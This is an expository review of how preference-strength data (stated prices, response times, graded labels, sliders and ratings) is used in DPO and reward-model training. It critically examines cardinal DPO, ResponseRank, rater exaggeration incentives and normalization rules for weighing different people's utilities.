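In their first experiment, Whitfill and Slocum used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that raters could practically compare whole models. Raters chose the better response to each prompt, said how much money each difference was worth, and then said which model they preferred overall. The researchers then used ordinary DPO and cardinal DPO separately to set a mixture of the two models, starting from equal shares. A method succeeded if it gave more weight to the model that the rater preferred.

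If each model has one fixed response per prompt, both methods reduce to simple rules. Let $\theta$ be the first model's share in the mixture, and suppose that it wins on $k$ of the three prompts. Ordinary DPO sets

$$\sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\right) = \frac{k}{3}$$

so it favors whichever model wins more prompts. Cardinal DPO sets $\beta \log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$ equal to the average price, counting prices in favor of the second model as negative. Suppose the first model's response is worth $5 more on one prompt, and the second model's responses are worth $1 and $1.50 more on the others. Ordinary DPO favors the second model by two wins to one. The average price is 83 cents in favor of the first, so cardinal DPO favors that one. The experiment therefore tests whether adding up prices predicts a rater's overall choice better than counting wins.

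Cardinal DPO picked the right model in 90.3% of 401 trials, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 trials where they disagreed, cardinal DPO was right 91.7% of the time and ordinary DPO 33.3%.

The last two percentages add up to more than 100 because either choice counted as right if the rater considered the models equally good. We can infer from the percentages that there were 12 such ties. In the other 36 disagreements, cardinal DPO was right 32 times and ordinary DPO four times. Both methods were wrong in 35 of the 353 trials where they agreed, so raters sometimes preferred a model that had fewer wins and a lower total price. They may have made mistakes, or they may care about something that can't be measured by adding up scores for individual prompts, such as consistency.

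This is the best evidence in the paper that prices carry information about trade-offs between prompts, because it compares the prices with the overall preference that the theory is about. It also avoids comparisons between people, since the same rater provided the prices and the final choice. But a rater who has just priced three differences can add them up before choosing a model, which may partly explain why the prices match the choice. Someone who used both models for a month might weigh the differences another way.

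The reported error margins are calculated as if the 401 trials were independent, but hired raters produced them, and each rater may have contributed many. Whitfill and Slocum also say they piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded one that looked promising. If the final sample includes the pilot answers, the reported advantage is probably somewhat too large.

### Prices from a simulated rater

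The second experiment replaced human raters with a reward model, whose scores served as the true utilities. Whitfill and Slocum used it to score pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a large public dataset. They labeled each pair with the exact difference in score for cardinal DPO, and only with which response scored higher for ordinary DPO. They then trained Mistral-7B, a small open language model, with each method. On 1,000 new prompts, cardinal DPO improved the average score by 50% more than ordinary DPO did. Cardinal DPO scored higher after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000.

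Whitfill and Slocum conclude that prices would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only one for every ten comparisons. The reported step counts support only one for every seven, and that assumes human prices would be as accurate as the simulated ones, which contained no error.

The simulation also put ordinary DPO at a disadvantage. The simulated rater never made a mistake, so the labels for ordinary DPO contained none of the information about preference strength that human errors can reveal. The same reward model produced the labels and graded the results, and Whitfill and Slocum had tuned it on CardinalPrefs. The experiment shows that exact information about preference strength can greatly improve training, but not that five people typing in prices provide such information.

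### Real prices and an unstable result

For the third experiment, Whitfill and Slocum repeated the training with the real CardinalPrefs labels. The first five rows of the table give the share of held-out pairs on which the trained model favored the rater's preferred response:

| Test | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
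| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on the benchmark Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal DPO was about as accurate overall as the method it was compared with, but it did better on pairs where raters put a high money value on the better answer, and worse on style. This is what one would expect if it gave up small gains in style for larger gains elsewhere. The two methods scored almost the same on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

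The differences are small, though, and the paper reports no error margins. A coin toss would be right on half the pairs, so neither model had learned much about which responses the raters preferred. The style percentages are consistent with a sample of only nine pairs, of which ordinary DPO got six right and cardinal DPO got five. Whitfill and Slocum correctly describe the Arena-Hard result as almost 55% more wins, but the original benchmark has 500 prompts, so the gap is about ten prompts.

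Weighting pairs by price also favors cardinal DPO, which was trained on prices. Claude's importance ratings are a more independent check, and with those weights cardinal DPO still leads by three percentage points.

When Whitfill and Slocum changed the penalty weight $\beta$, the results swung widely:

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | All pairs: ordinary DPO | All pairs: cardinal DPO | Weighted by price: ordinary DPO | Weighted by price: cardinal DPO |
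|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 47.2% | 75.6% |
| 0.1 | 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.25 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 28.2% |

Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence that the result is robust, because cardinal DPO did at least as well as ordinary DPO at every setting. But changing $\beta$ moved cardinal DPO's price-weighted accuracy by 47 percentage points, about twelve times the 3.9-point gap between the two methods in the main experiment. At $\beta = 0.25$, both methods did much worse than chance, which suggests a problem with the training or the measurement. Oddly, Whitfill and Slocum chose 0.1 over the original recipe's 0.01 because they found it improved performance, yet cardinal DPO did far better at 0.01 on every measure they report for both settings.

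Some sensitivity to $\beta$ is to be expected, because Cardinal DPO's target shift in the log-odds between two responses is $w/\beta$. For a price of 1, the target is 4 at $\beta = 0.25$, 10 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 100 at $\beta = 0.01$. Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the prices so that their standard deviation matched that of Bradley-Terry scores. This is a sensible convention, but the theory does not guarantee that it makes the two methods equally conservative at a given $\beta$.

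As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated these experiments with new raters or a newer model. Other researchers have continued to work on training with data on how strongly raters prefer an answer, but they often use grades instead of prices. For example, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds graded preferences to DPO and by default treats the grades as equally spaced, which is the assumption Whitfill and Slocum wanted to avoid by using money.

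### Do the prices refute the Bradley-Terry model?

Whitfill and Slocum also use their data to argue that Bradley-Terry scores don't measure strength of preference. In their view, the Bradley-Terry model implies that values follow a logistic distribution, but the distribution of prices in their dataset has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve.

In the version of the model that Dong and colleagues set out, the assumption is about the random error in a rater's perception of each response, not about how utility differences vary from one pair to the next. That variation depends on which pairs researchers collect. If every pair in a dataset differed by one spelling mistake, all the prices might be close to 10 cents and the plot would show a single spike, but the raters' choices on each pair could still follow the logistic formula exactly.

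A real test would need many choices and prices for the same pairs. If responses priced $1 higher win 73% of the time, the model predicts that those priced $2 higher will win 88% of the time, assuming the error is the same size everywhere. CardinalPrefs can't be used for this test because nearly every pair has only one label.

As a second argument, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model with cardinal DPO and another with ordinary DPO, then checked how closely each model's score gaps matched prices on new pairs. The squared error was 56% lower for cardinal DPO. They reason that the errors would have been similar if the prices were only noise, or if ordinary labels already captured strength of preference.

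But cardinal DPO was trained to minimize this error, which gives it an advantage even when the prices contain no information about stakes. Suppose the better response is always obvious, but raters name $1 or $3 at random. Cardinal DPO learns to predict $2 every time, and its average squared error is 1. If ordinary DPO gives every pair a gap of 4, its average squared error is 5, so cardinal DPO's error is 80% lower.

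The test can also penalize ordinary DPO for using a different unit. Scores of 2, 4 and 6 are exactly twice prices of $1, $2 and $3, so they would work just as well as the prices for choosing between models, but their squared error is large. A fairer comparison would first rescale each model's scores to fit the prices as well as possible, then check which model better predicts the differences among the prices.

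The Bradley-Terry model may still be a poor guide to stakes. The argument about spelling and medical advice doesn't depend on either test.

### Prices that nobody pays

The raters never spent any money. Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge that real payments would be better but difficult to arrange for language models. They cite a 2005 meta-analysis by James Murphy and colleagues to support the view that real and hypothetical payments don't differ greatly.

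Exaggeration, however large, doesn't affect the choice between models if it inflates every price by the same factor. Uneven exaggeration can change which model is chosen. Suppose a rater says $6 for safer medical advice and $1 for a better poem, but would really pay only $2 for the advice and $1 for the poem. The stated prices favor a model that gives the safer advice over one that writes three better poems, although the rater would really pay more for the three poems.

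The standard way economists encourage honest answers is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism. A person states the most they would pay for an item, and the seller's price doesn't depend on the answer. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the person buys at that price. Otherwise, they don't buy. Bidding too low risks missing a good deal and bidding too high risks overpaying, so the best bid is what the item is worth to them.

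Two studies from 2026 used this mechanism to value language models, but neither carried out the sales. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk with four models and bid up to $10 for a weekly subscription to each. On average, people bid 43 cents more for the best-liked model than for the standard one. Within a topic, a person's highest bid and highest rating went to the same model 72.3% of the time, so bids and ratings measure related but not identical things. People who better understood how much a winning bidder pays bid less, by about 50 cents for each practice question on this that they answered correctly. That difference is larger than the 43-cent gap between the best-liked and standard models.

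Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, asked 117 people to rate text from four anonymous models and bid for access to their favorite. Bids had no statistically significant relationship with how beautiful people found the writing. The estimated effect was about 52 cents per unit of perceived beauty, against an average bid of $6.70. This is weak evidence for Whitfill and Slocum's view that style is worth little, because a sample this small could easily miss a modest effect. Karim also warns that using hypothetical payments may have hidden an effect.

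More fundamentally, raters may have no definite value to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people asked for an opinion often make up an answer on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority's verdict on whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This objection also applies to ordinary preference labels, but it is stronger for prices, because a rater with only a vague preference for one response can honestly pick it without having any idea whether the difference is worth 50 cents or $5.

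### Whose money counts

The price a person names depends on what a better response does for them and on what a dollar is worth to them. If $\Delta u$ is the gain in utility and $\lambda$ is the utility of an extra dollar, then

$$w = \frac{\Delta u}{\lambda}$$

Suppose a better answer gives Ana and Ben the same gain of 6 units of utility, but an extra dollar is worth 1 unit to Ana and 3 to Ben, who is poorer. Ana will pay up to $6 for the better answer, and Ben up to $2. If a developer adds up these dollar amounts, Ana's preferences get three times the weight of Ben's.

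Judging by Kirk and colleagues' data, such differences between people can be large. After accounting for the model and the topic, differences between people made up 62% of the remaining variation in bids but only 23% of the variation in ratings from 0 to 100. Some people bid more for everything. A CardinalPrefs price concerns the difference between two responses, so a habit of adding the same amount to every bid would cancel out, but a habit of tripling every value would triple the price.

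In Whitfill and Slocum's theory, the only preference that counts is the developer's, and raters help to measure it. They can therefore reply that they aren't adding up people's welfare. But raters report what they would pay themselves, not what the developer would pay, and the two amounts can differ a great deal. For example, if a prompt asks for help with a crime, the user might pay well for a detailed response that the developer would pay to prevent.

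OpenAI has used many people's stated prices to decide how many tasks each category of a benchmark should get. *LifeVal* (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark, which covers everyday tasks for an AI assistant, such as managing finances or finding childcare. The researchers surveyed 3,837 Americans. Each person considered up to 30 activities and stated the most they would have paid over all of 2025 for a perfect digital assistant's help with each one.

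Yang and colleagues kept only the 1,826 people who passed all five checks of attention and understanding. They capped the answers at the 95th percentile, averaged them for each activity, and set targets for the number of tasks in proportion to these averages. Household activities and services account for 29% of the total value, and government services and civic obligations for less than 3%.

These weights compare people as well as tasks. Up to the cap, someone who offers $400 for help with investments has as much influence as 20 people who offer $20 each for help with applying for benefits, even if the benefits matter more to each of them. The survey recruited people to match the US income distribution, which ensures that poorer people are asked but doesn't make their dollars count for more. The researchers then excluded more than half of the respondents, so the final sample may not match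 that distribution.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the answers depend on framing and on what people imagine such an assistant could do. They compared their results with household spending, wages for similar work and how people feel during each activity, which explained only about 40% of the variation. The stated prices may reflect value the other measures miss, as Yang and colleagues believe, or they may contain a lot of error.

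### Dividing by a standard deviation

Whitfill and Slocum handle differences between raters by dividing each rater's prices by that rater's own standard deviation. This can remove the effect of wealth. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026), a paper on statistical models of choice, shows that if income only changes what a dollar is worth to a person, it scales all of that person's prices by the same factor. For example, a person with four times the average income might offer twice as much for everything. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels that factor of two.

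Whitfill and Slocum justify the division by citing their uniqueness theorem, under which all rewards can be multiplied by the same number. That justification covers a single rater. If Ana provided all the prices, dividing them by 10 would not change any trade-off.

With several raters, each rater's prices have a different divisor, which the theorem doesn't cover. If Ana's standard deviation is $6 and Ben's is $2, then $6 from Ana counts the same as $2 from Ben. This is right if Ana is richer but otherwise similar to Ben, and wrong if a dollar is worth the same to both and better responses help Ana three times as much. The prices would be identical in both cases, so it's impossible to tell from them which is true. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes a comparison between people, because it assumes that all raters' preferences are equally strong overall.

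The division can also distort trade-offs between prompts, because each training example in CardinalPrefs has just one rater. Suppose Ana prices three medical corrections at $10, $20 and $30, while Ben prices three improvements to poems at 10, 20 and 30 cents. Dividing each set by its own standard deviation makes the two sets identical, which removes the hundredfold difference between medicine and poetry that the prices were meant to measure.

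If Ana and Ben had each received a random mix of both kinds of prompt, both would have put higher prices on the medical corrections, and the division would have preserved that difference. With about 5,000 pairs per rater, random assignment would make the mixes very similar. Whitfill and Slocum don't report how they assigned pairs.

They find that the pooled prices form a distribution with a single peak after the division, and take this as a sign that combining raters causes no problem. But any five sets of prices that cluster around zero will tend to form a single peak once they all have the same standard deviation, even if one rater priced only medicine and another only poems.

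As with ordinary labels, it would help if all raters judged some of the same pairs. If the improvements in those pairs are worth the same to Ana and Ben, but her prices are three times as high as his, the developer can divide all her prices by three and keep the difference between medicine and poetry. Whitfill and Slocum had a small set of shared pairs but used it only to measure agreement.

Kaufmann (2025), in *ResponseRank*, is more cautious and compares signals of preference strength only within groups, such as the answers of a single rater. Ana's answers then show which of her own preferences are stronger, without anyone having to decide whether $6 from Ana equals $2 from Ben. But if Ana labels only medical prompts and Ben labels only poetry prompts, no direct comparison links the two kinds of prompt.

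## Response times, sliders and rating scales

Raters who have to name a price may not have one in mind. Without asking raters anything more, labeling software often records data related to strength of preference, such as how long a rater took to choose. Raters can also report strength directly, by calling a response "slightly better" or by scoring each response on its own. In each case, the developer needs some reason to think that a step on the scale means the same thing for every prompt and rater.

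### Ranking a rater's own comparisons

Kaufmann's ResponseRank combines ordinary preference labels with a signal of preference strength, typically the rater's response time. It assumes that a faster choice reflects a stronger preference, but only among comparisons made under similar conditions. The developer therefore sorts the comparisons into groups, such as one per rater, and ranks each group from fastest to slowest. If Ana always takes twice as long as Ben, neither ranking changes. If Ana leaves for lunch halfway through one comparison, that comparison drops to the bottom of her ranking, but her other comparisons stay in the same order.

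Training then looks for scores whose gaps follow the rankings. Let $s_j$ be the score gap between the preferred and the rejected response in the comparison ranked $j$th out of $n$. The method gives the whole ranking a probability of

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_j} + e^{s_{j+1}} + \dots + e^{s_n} + 1}$$

and adjusts the scores to make the observed rankings as probable as possible. The 1 stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero that always comes last, which discourages scores that put a rejected response ahead. For a group with a single comparison, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

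Suppose Ana chose quickly on a dosage prompt and slowly on a poem prompt. If the gaps are 2 for the dose and 1 for the poem, her ranking has a probability of 49%. If the gaps are reversed, the probability is 22%. Training therefore favors a larger gap for the dose. The Bradley-Terry model ignores response times and gives her two choices a joint probability of 64% in both cases.

Ranking the gaps in utility between options can also show how many times larger one gap is than another, if there are enough options in between. Kaufmann cites a 1955 theorem by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet, which shows that the order of all utility differences then determines the utilities up to a multiplier and a constant. For example, if going from a dull poem to a decent one is as big a step as going from the decent one to a charming one, the decent poem's utility is halfway between the other two. If the correct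 dose is worth ten such steps, we also know the exchange rate between the two prompts.

This works only if the dosage and poem comparisons are in the same group. A developer who groups comparisons by topic to keep conditions similar loses the information needed to weigh one topic against the other.

### Why a slow choice is ambiguous

Psychologists often describe choices with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person collects noisy evidence until the balance in favor of one option reaches a threshold. A stronger preference makes the evidence build up faster. In the simplest version, the average time to decide is

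$$\frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

where $a$ is the threshold, $v$ is the strength of the preference, and the noise has size 1. A hasty rater with a threshold of 1 and a preference of 0.1 takes 1.0 units of time on average. So does a cautious rater with a threshold of 2 and a preference of 2, which is 20 times as strong. Many repeated choices would tell them apart, because the hasty rater would pick the better option only 55% of the time and the cautious one almost always. One label and one time can't.

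The recorded time also includes reading. In MultiPref, a preference dataset that Kaufmann used, a typical rater's times correlated with text length at 0.47. A choice can therefore be slow because the rater values the options almost equally, the text is long or the rater reads slowly. Grouping by rater removes stable differences in speed between raters, and grouping by length removes some of the reading time, but tiredness and boredom can still affect the times. Kaufmann also cites evidence that people sometimes deliberate longest over conflicting options that they value highly.

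Even a perfect measure of decision time would mostly show how easy a choice was. A rater may notice a spelling fix in two seconds but need two minutes to work out which painkiller dose is safe, so ranking by speed would put the spelling fix above the safe dose. Agreement rates also mostly show how easy a choice was, but decision times can add information where agreement rates are hardest to use. According to research Kaufmann cites, decision times are most informative when preferences are strong and nearly all choices go the same way.

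### What ResponseRank's experiments found

Kaufmann first tested the method on simulated raters whose utilities were known. Each run had 50 training comparisons, and the raters' speeds differed widely. The main measure was the correlation between the true and fitted sizes of utility differences. A correlation of 0 means that the model has learned nothing about preference strength.

ResponseRank raised the correlation from the Bradley-Terry model's 0.53 to 0.68 when response times came from a simple formula with random noise, and from 0.50 to 0.56 when they came from the drift-diffusion model. Ranking all the raters' comparisons together, instead of in groups, lowered the correlations to 0.38 and 0.33, which is worse than the Bradley-Terry model, which ignores time. The improvement therefore depended on the grouping, but the simulation was built so that faster choices tended to reflect stronger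 preferences.

MultiPref provided a test with real people. It contains about 10,000 pairs of responses, and four of its 227 raters judged each pair. Kaufmann trained reward models on one randomly chosen judgment per pair, adding a different signal of strength each time, and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The scores are averages over 30 runs:

| Signal used to rank comparisons | RewardBench 2 score |
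|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Time taken | 47.2% |
| Rater's own report of a "slight" or "clear" preference | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four raters | 55.6% |

Response times did no better than a random order. One likely reason is that MultiPref's raters also recorded the strength of their preferences, judged several qualities separately and justified their answers, which added to the recorded time. For a typical rater, the correlation between time and agreement was only −0.08. Grouping by text length as well weakened it to −0.05, so part of this small correlation came from raters agreeing slightly less about longer texts.

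The gain from reported strength was small enough to be chance. The gain from agreement was clearer. With agreement as the signal, ResponseRank needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the Bradley-Terry model. But measuring agreement takes four judgments per pair, so ResponseRank used about 2.8 times as many judgments in total. The benchmark is also a poor test of trade-offs between prompts, because it mainly checks whether a reward model prefers the right response to each prompt.

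Kaufmann also trained policies for simulated robots and a driving task, using exact differences in reward as the signal of preference strength. ResponseRank usually led to better policies, but with five runs per setting, many of the differences were within the margin of error.

### Graded labels

Developers have also asked raters to grade their preferences. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three ways of using the grades. For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta subtracted a margin $m$ from the score gap in the reward model's loss:

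$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$$

In one version, the margin was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". A "significantly better" pair therefore needs a score gap larger by 3 than a "negligibly better" pair to reach the same loss. Another method, used with the HelpSteer2 dataset, adds no margin and multiplies the whole loss by 3, 2 or 1 according to the grade. Gunter and colleagues (2024) turned each grade into a target probability, for example 95% for the strongest grade and 75% for "slightly better".

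These methods can disagree about which response is better. Suppose 70% of raters call response A slightly better than response B, and 30% call B significantly better. The best-fitting scores are:

| Treatment of the grades | Result |
|---|---|
| Ignored | A leads by 0.85 |
| Margins of 1 and 3 | A leads by 1.31 |
| Loss multiplied by 1 and 3 | B leads by 0.25 |
| Target probabilities of 75% and 95% | A leads by 0.16 |

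The margins increase A's lead even though B's supporters have the stronger preference. A single label can push the scores apart with only limited force, however large its margin. Labels from B's supporters are already close to that limit, so a larger margin for them would hardly help B. Multiplying a label's loss by a factor greater than one raises the limit.

Assigning margins of 0, 1, 2 and 3 also assumes that the steps between grades are equal, which raters never said. Suppose a change to a model makes one medical response significantly better and four poems slightly worse. If "significantly" counts as 3 and "slightly" as 1, the net value of the change is $3 - 4 = -1$. If "significantly" should count as 10, the same grades give $10 - 4 = 6$.

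Afsharrad and colleagues avoid this assumption with ordinal regression, which estimates the boundaries between grades from the data. A rater perceives the score gap $s$ with some random error and reports the grade whose range contains the result. If a grade covers the range from $c_1$ to $c_2$, its probability is

$$\sigma(c_2 - s) - \sigma(c_1 - s)$$

For example, if "slightly better" covers score gaps from 0.5 to 2.5 and the true gap is 2, raters choose that grade 44% of the time and a stronger one 38% of the time. Training estimates the boundaries between grades along with the scores, so one grade can cover a much wider range than another.

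On new data, the predicted grade was within one step of the actual grade about 85% of the time. The resulting reward models did about as well as those with hand-set margins, or better. Afsharrad and colleagues had to penalize large values. Without the penalty, if the scores fit every grade, scaling up the scores and boundaries together can keep lowering the loss.

Ordinal regression still assumes that the boundaries and the size of the error are the same for every rater and prompt. If a rater says "significantly better" both when one poem is clearly nicer than another and when one response prevents a poisoning, both improvements fall into the same range. Separate boundaries for each rater could correct for strict and generous raters, but the developer would still need to assume something about the raters' errors to put their utility gaps in a common unit.

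*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving the grades a numerical meaning in the raters' instructions. "Slightly better" would mean that 75% of the population prefers the response, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.10. A plain-language summary of the paper uses 60% instead, which gives a gap of only 0.41. With either number, all raters would at least be estimating the same thing, the share of people who prefer the response. But that share measures agreement, so a rater who followed the instructions would have to give the top grade to a spelling fix that everyone notices.

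The same paper describes how Meta used graded labels for Llama 3. Raters again chose among four grades, but the developers kept only the pairs with the top two grades and merged those grades into one. The reward model therefore received no information about differences in preference strength among the remaining pairs.

### Sliders and absolute ratings

A slider lets a rater place a marker anywhere between two responses. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, use a family of models that can turn the marker's position into a score gap. Let the slider run from −1 to 1, and suppose that raters are equally likely to put the marker anywhere when two responses are equally good. Then a score gap of $\Delta$ leads to an average position of

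$$\coth(\Delta) - \frac{1}{\Delta}$$

A gap of 1 gives 0.31, a gap of 2 gives 0.54 and a gap of 10 gives 0.90, so equal distances on the slider stand for larger differences near its ends. This curve depends on the assumption about equally good responses.

With absolute ratings, a rater scores each response separately, and the developer can fit a reward model by minimizing the squared difference between the model's scores and the ratings. A rating scale has the same numbers on every prompt, but people may not use them in the same way. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed 29,347 ratings from 1,396 people in the PRISM dataset. In the median conversation, the best and worst of up to four responses to the opening prompt were 52 points apart on a scale from 1 to 100. The differences may have mattered a lot, or people may spread their ratings out whatever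 the prompt, in which case a trivial prompt and an important one could both produce a 52-point gap.

The same people had also rated how important seven qualities of a response were to them, from 0 to 100. These ratings clustered near the top, with averages of 90 for helpfulness, 89 for factuality and 87 for fluency. Someone who gives fluency 87 cannot use this scale to show that factuality matters ten times as much. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at how each person's ratings differed from that person's own average. This left nothing to analyze for the 33 people who had rated all seven qualities the same.

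Even these relative priorities were weak predictors of which concrete features people rewarded when they rated responses, and specific requests were better ones. People who had asked for shorter responses, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight in their ratings.

Average ratings also depend on which raters are included. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, mean ratings changed by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

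Ratings and comparisons can make up for each other's weaknesses. If two responses both get the top rating, a direct comparison can still separate them. Fageot and colleagues fit one set of scores to both kinds of data by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item, whose score they estimate. In experiments with synthetic data, collecting both worked better than using the same budget for either one alone when ranking the best items correctly mattered most and the comparisons concentrated on those items.

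A developer could also use the imaginary item to compare responses to different prompts, such as an answer about dosage and a poem, by measuring each against it. But all ratings share the same imaginary item, so this assumes that every rater holds responses to every prompt to the same standard.

In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) study how to choose the best few candidates from a large pool. Their method can use thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings early to find the good candidates, and comparisons later to decide between them. In simulations it beat the few existing methods. They warn that ratings can look more useful than they are, because ratings show how good the candidates are on average, which doesn't help to choose between them. They also note that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different raters.

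How much ratings add depends on what the developer wants to learn. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) analyzed the HelpSteer3 dataset and found that win-or-loss labels contained most of the information needed to recover raters' overall preference, and that scores added little. But the strength of a preference matters least when the task is to recover which of two responses to one prompt raters prefer.

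### Raters who exaggerate

Hired raters who stand in for a developer may have little reason to distort their answers, but people who will use the model themselves have more. Suppose Ana prefers response A to response B by 3 points, Ben prefers B to A by 4, and the developer chooses the response with the higher total of reported strengths. If both report honestly, B wins. If Ana reports 10 instead, A wins, so she gains 3 and Ben loses 4. Ben can respond by reporting 11. If the scale has a maximum, both will end up reporting it, and their reports will show only which response each prefers.

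Raters can still have reason to lie when a system records only wins and losses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that raters can gain from false labels when RLHF pools them like a Borda count. For example, a rater who wants response A to win might mark a bad response as better than A's closest rival.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that raters cannot gain by lying under a more restrictive scheme, in which each person votes for one of two options on each prompt and an extra vote for an option never makes it less likely. A false vote affects only that prompt, where it can only hurt the person who cast it. Ordinary RLHF approaches such a rule if raters make no errors and the model faces the same mix of two-way choices in use as in training. This is compatible with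 the result about Borda counts, because lying about a rival requires at least three responses.

The scheme ignores how strongly people hold their preferences, which prevents exaggeration. One version follows the preference of a randomly chosen person on each prompt. If a small group cares intensely and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite, the resulting loss in average utility has no upper limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses, because that pattern did not arise. But they used a Bradley-Terry model to estimate each person's strength of preference from their choices, so how consistently a person chose may have affected the estimates.

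A median also limits exaggeration. If three people report 1, 2 and 3, and the third changes their report to 300, the average rises from 2 to 101 but the median stays at 2. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies a median to the weight that each rater appears to give to each feature of a response, and shows that a rater can't gain by reversing the sign of a weight. But the median of 1, 1 and −10 is 1, although the average is negative, so a median too can override a minority with much more at stake. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the result as a trade-off between honest reporting and the quality of the final policy.

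Another option is to give each rater a fixed budget of points to divide among prompts. Ana can then exaggerate on one prompt only by giving up influence on another. However, a simple budget gives her an incentive to put all her points on one prompt. Suppose she values a better response at 4 on a dosage prompt and at 3 on a poem prompt, and each point raises the chance of her preferred response by one percentage point. With seven points, honest reports of 4 and 3 gain her $(4 \times 4 + 3 \times 3)/100 = 0.25$, while putting all seven on the dosage prompt gains her 0.28.

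Quadratic voting fixes this by making each additional point on a prompt use up more of the budget than the last, so Ana does best by reporting honestly. If the squares of her points may add up to at most 25, her honest report of 4 and 3 still gains her 0.25, but the most she can put on the dosage prompt is 5, which gains her only 0.20.

This holds only if a point has the same effect on every prompt. If the other raters have already made the correct dose certain to win, Ana should put all her points on the poem. Raters also usually see prompts one at a time, so they would have to guess how many important ones are still to come.

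ResponseRank's rankings limit exaggeration in a similar way. Moving one of Ana's comparisons up moves another down, and answering everything quickly leaves the ranking unchanged. She could still answer faster on the prompts she most wants to influence. Like a fixed budget, a ranking of her own comparisons doesn't show whether better responses matter more to her overall than to Ben.

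## Rules for putting different people on one scale

Suppose a developer knows Ana's and Ben's utilities, but each only up to a separate multiplier and constant. This isn't enough to determine how to weigh her gains against his. One remedy is normalization, which rescales each person's utilities by a fixed rule before adding them up. Several such rules look fair, but which response gets the highest total can depend on the rule used.

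Say Ana and Ben share an assistant and have these utilities for four responses to a prompt:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

C would suit both Ana and Ben, but C and D are no longer available. The developer has to choose between A, which Ana prefers, and B, which Ben prefers.

### Equal ranges and equal spreads

Range normalization gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1:

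$$\tilde u_i(y) = \frac{u_i(y) - \min u_i}{\max u_i - \min u_i}$$

Adding up these numbers is called relative utilitarianism, a rule that the economists Dhillon and Mertens derived from axioms in 1999. Over the four responses, Ana's and Ben's utilities already run from 0 to 1. Response A totals 1 and response B totals 0.9, so A wins.

Variance normalization divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which is 0.5 for Ana and about 0.406 for Ben. Ana's preference for A then has a strength of $1/0.5 = 2.00$, and Ben's preference for B has a strength of $0.9/0.406 = 2.22$, so B wins.

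The rules disagree because Ana's utilities all lie at the ends of her range, which gives her the largest standard deviation that a range of 1 allows. Dividing by that standard deviation reduces her influence. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue that this is an improvement. They want a rule that gives everyone an "equal say". They mostly discuss moral theories instead of people, but the mathematics is the same.

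In their main case against equal ranges, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. Equal ranges make the lie as bad under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the first, so Sophie must tell the truth, even if her confidence in the second theory were only 0.000001%. Using equal standard deviations instead shrinks the range of a theory that sorts nearly everything into two classes.

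Sen had objected earlier that equal ranges are only one of several symmetrical rules. Another rule sets each person's worst option to 0 and makes their utilities add up to 1. In the example, this makes Ana's preference for A worth 0.50 and Ben's preference for B only 0.32. If Ben's utilities were reversed, so that he loved A and cared little for the rest, his preference for A over B would be worth 0.75. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject such rules because they treat someone who hates one option differently from someone who loves one.

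They also formalize equal say in two ways. They tentatively prefer variance normalization because reasonable axioms lead to it under both formalizations, but lead to range normalization under only one.

None of this shows that people with equal ranges or spreads have the same amount at stake. Suppose the prompt is about Ana's medication, and Ben is only curious. Even if the choice matters a hundred times as much to her, normalization gives them similar influence. This is a serious objection to the claim that everyone's best options are equally good and their worst options equally bad. It has less force if the developer only wants to stop people with very strong preferences from deciding everything, or if there is no fact about whose preference is stronger and people still need a procedure they can accept.

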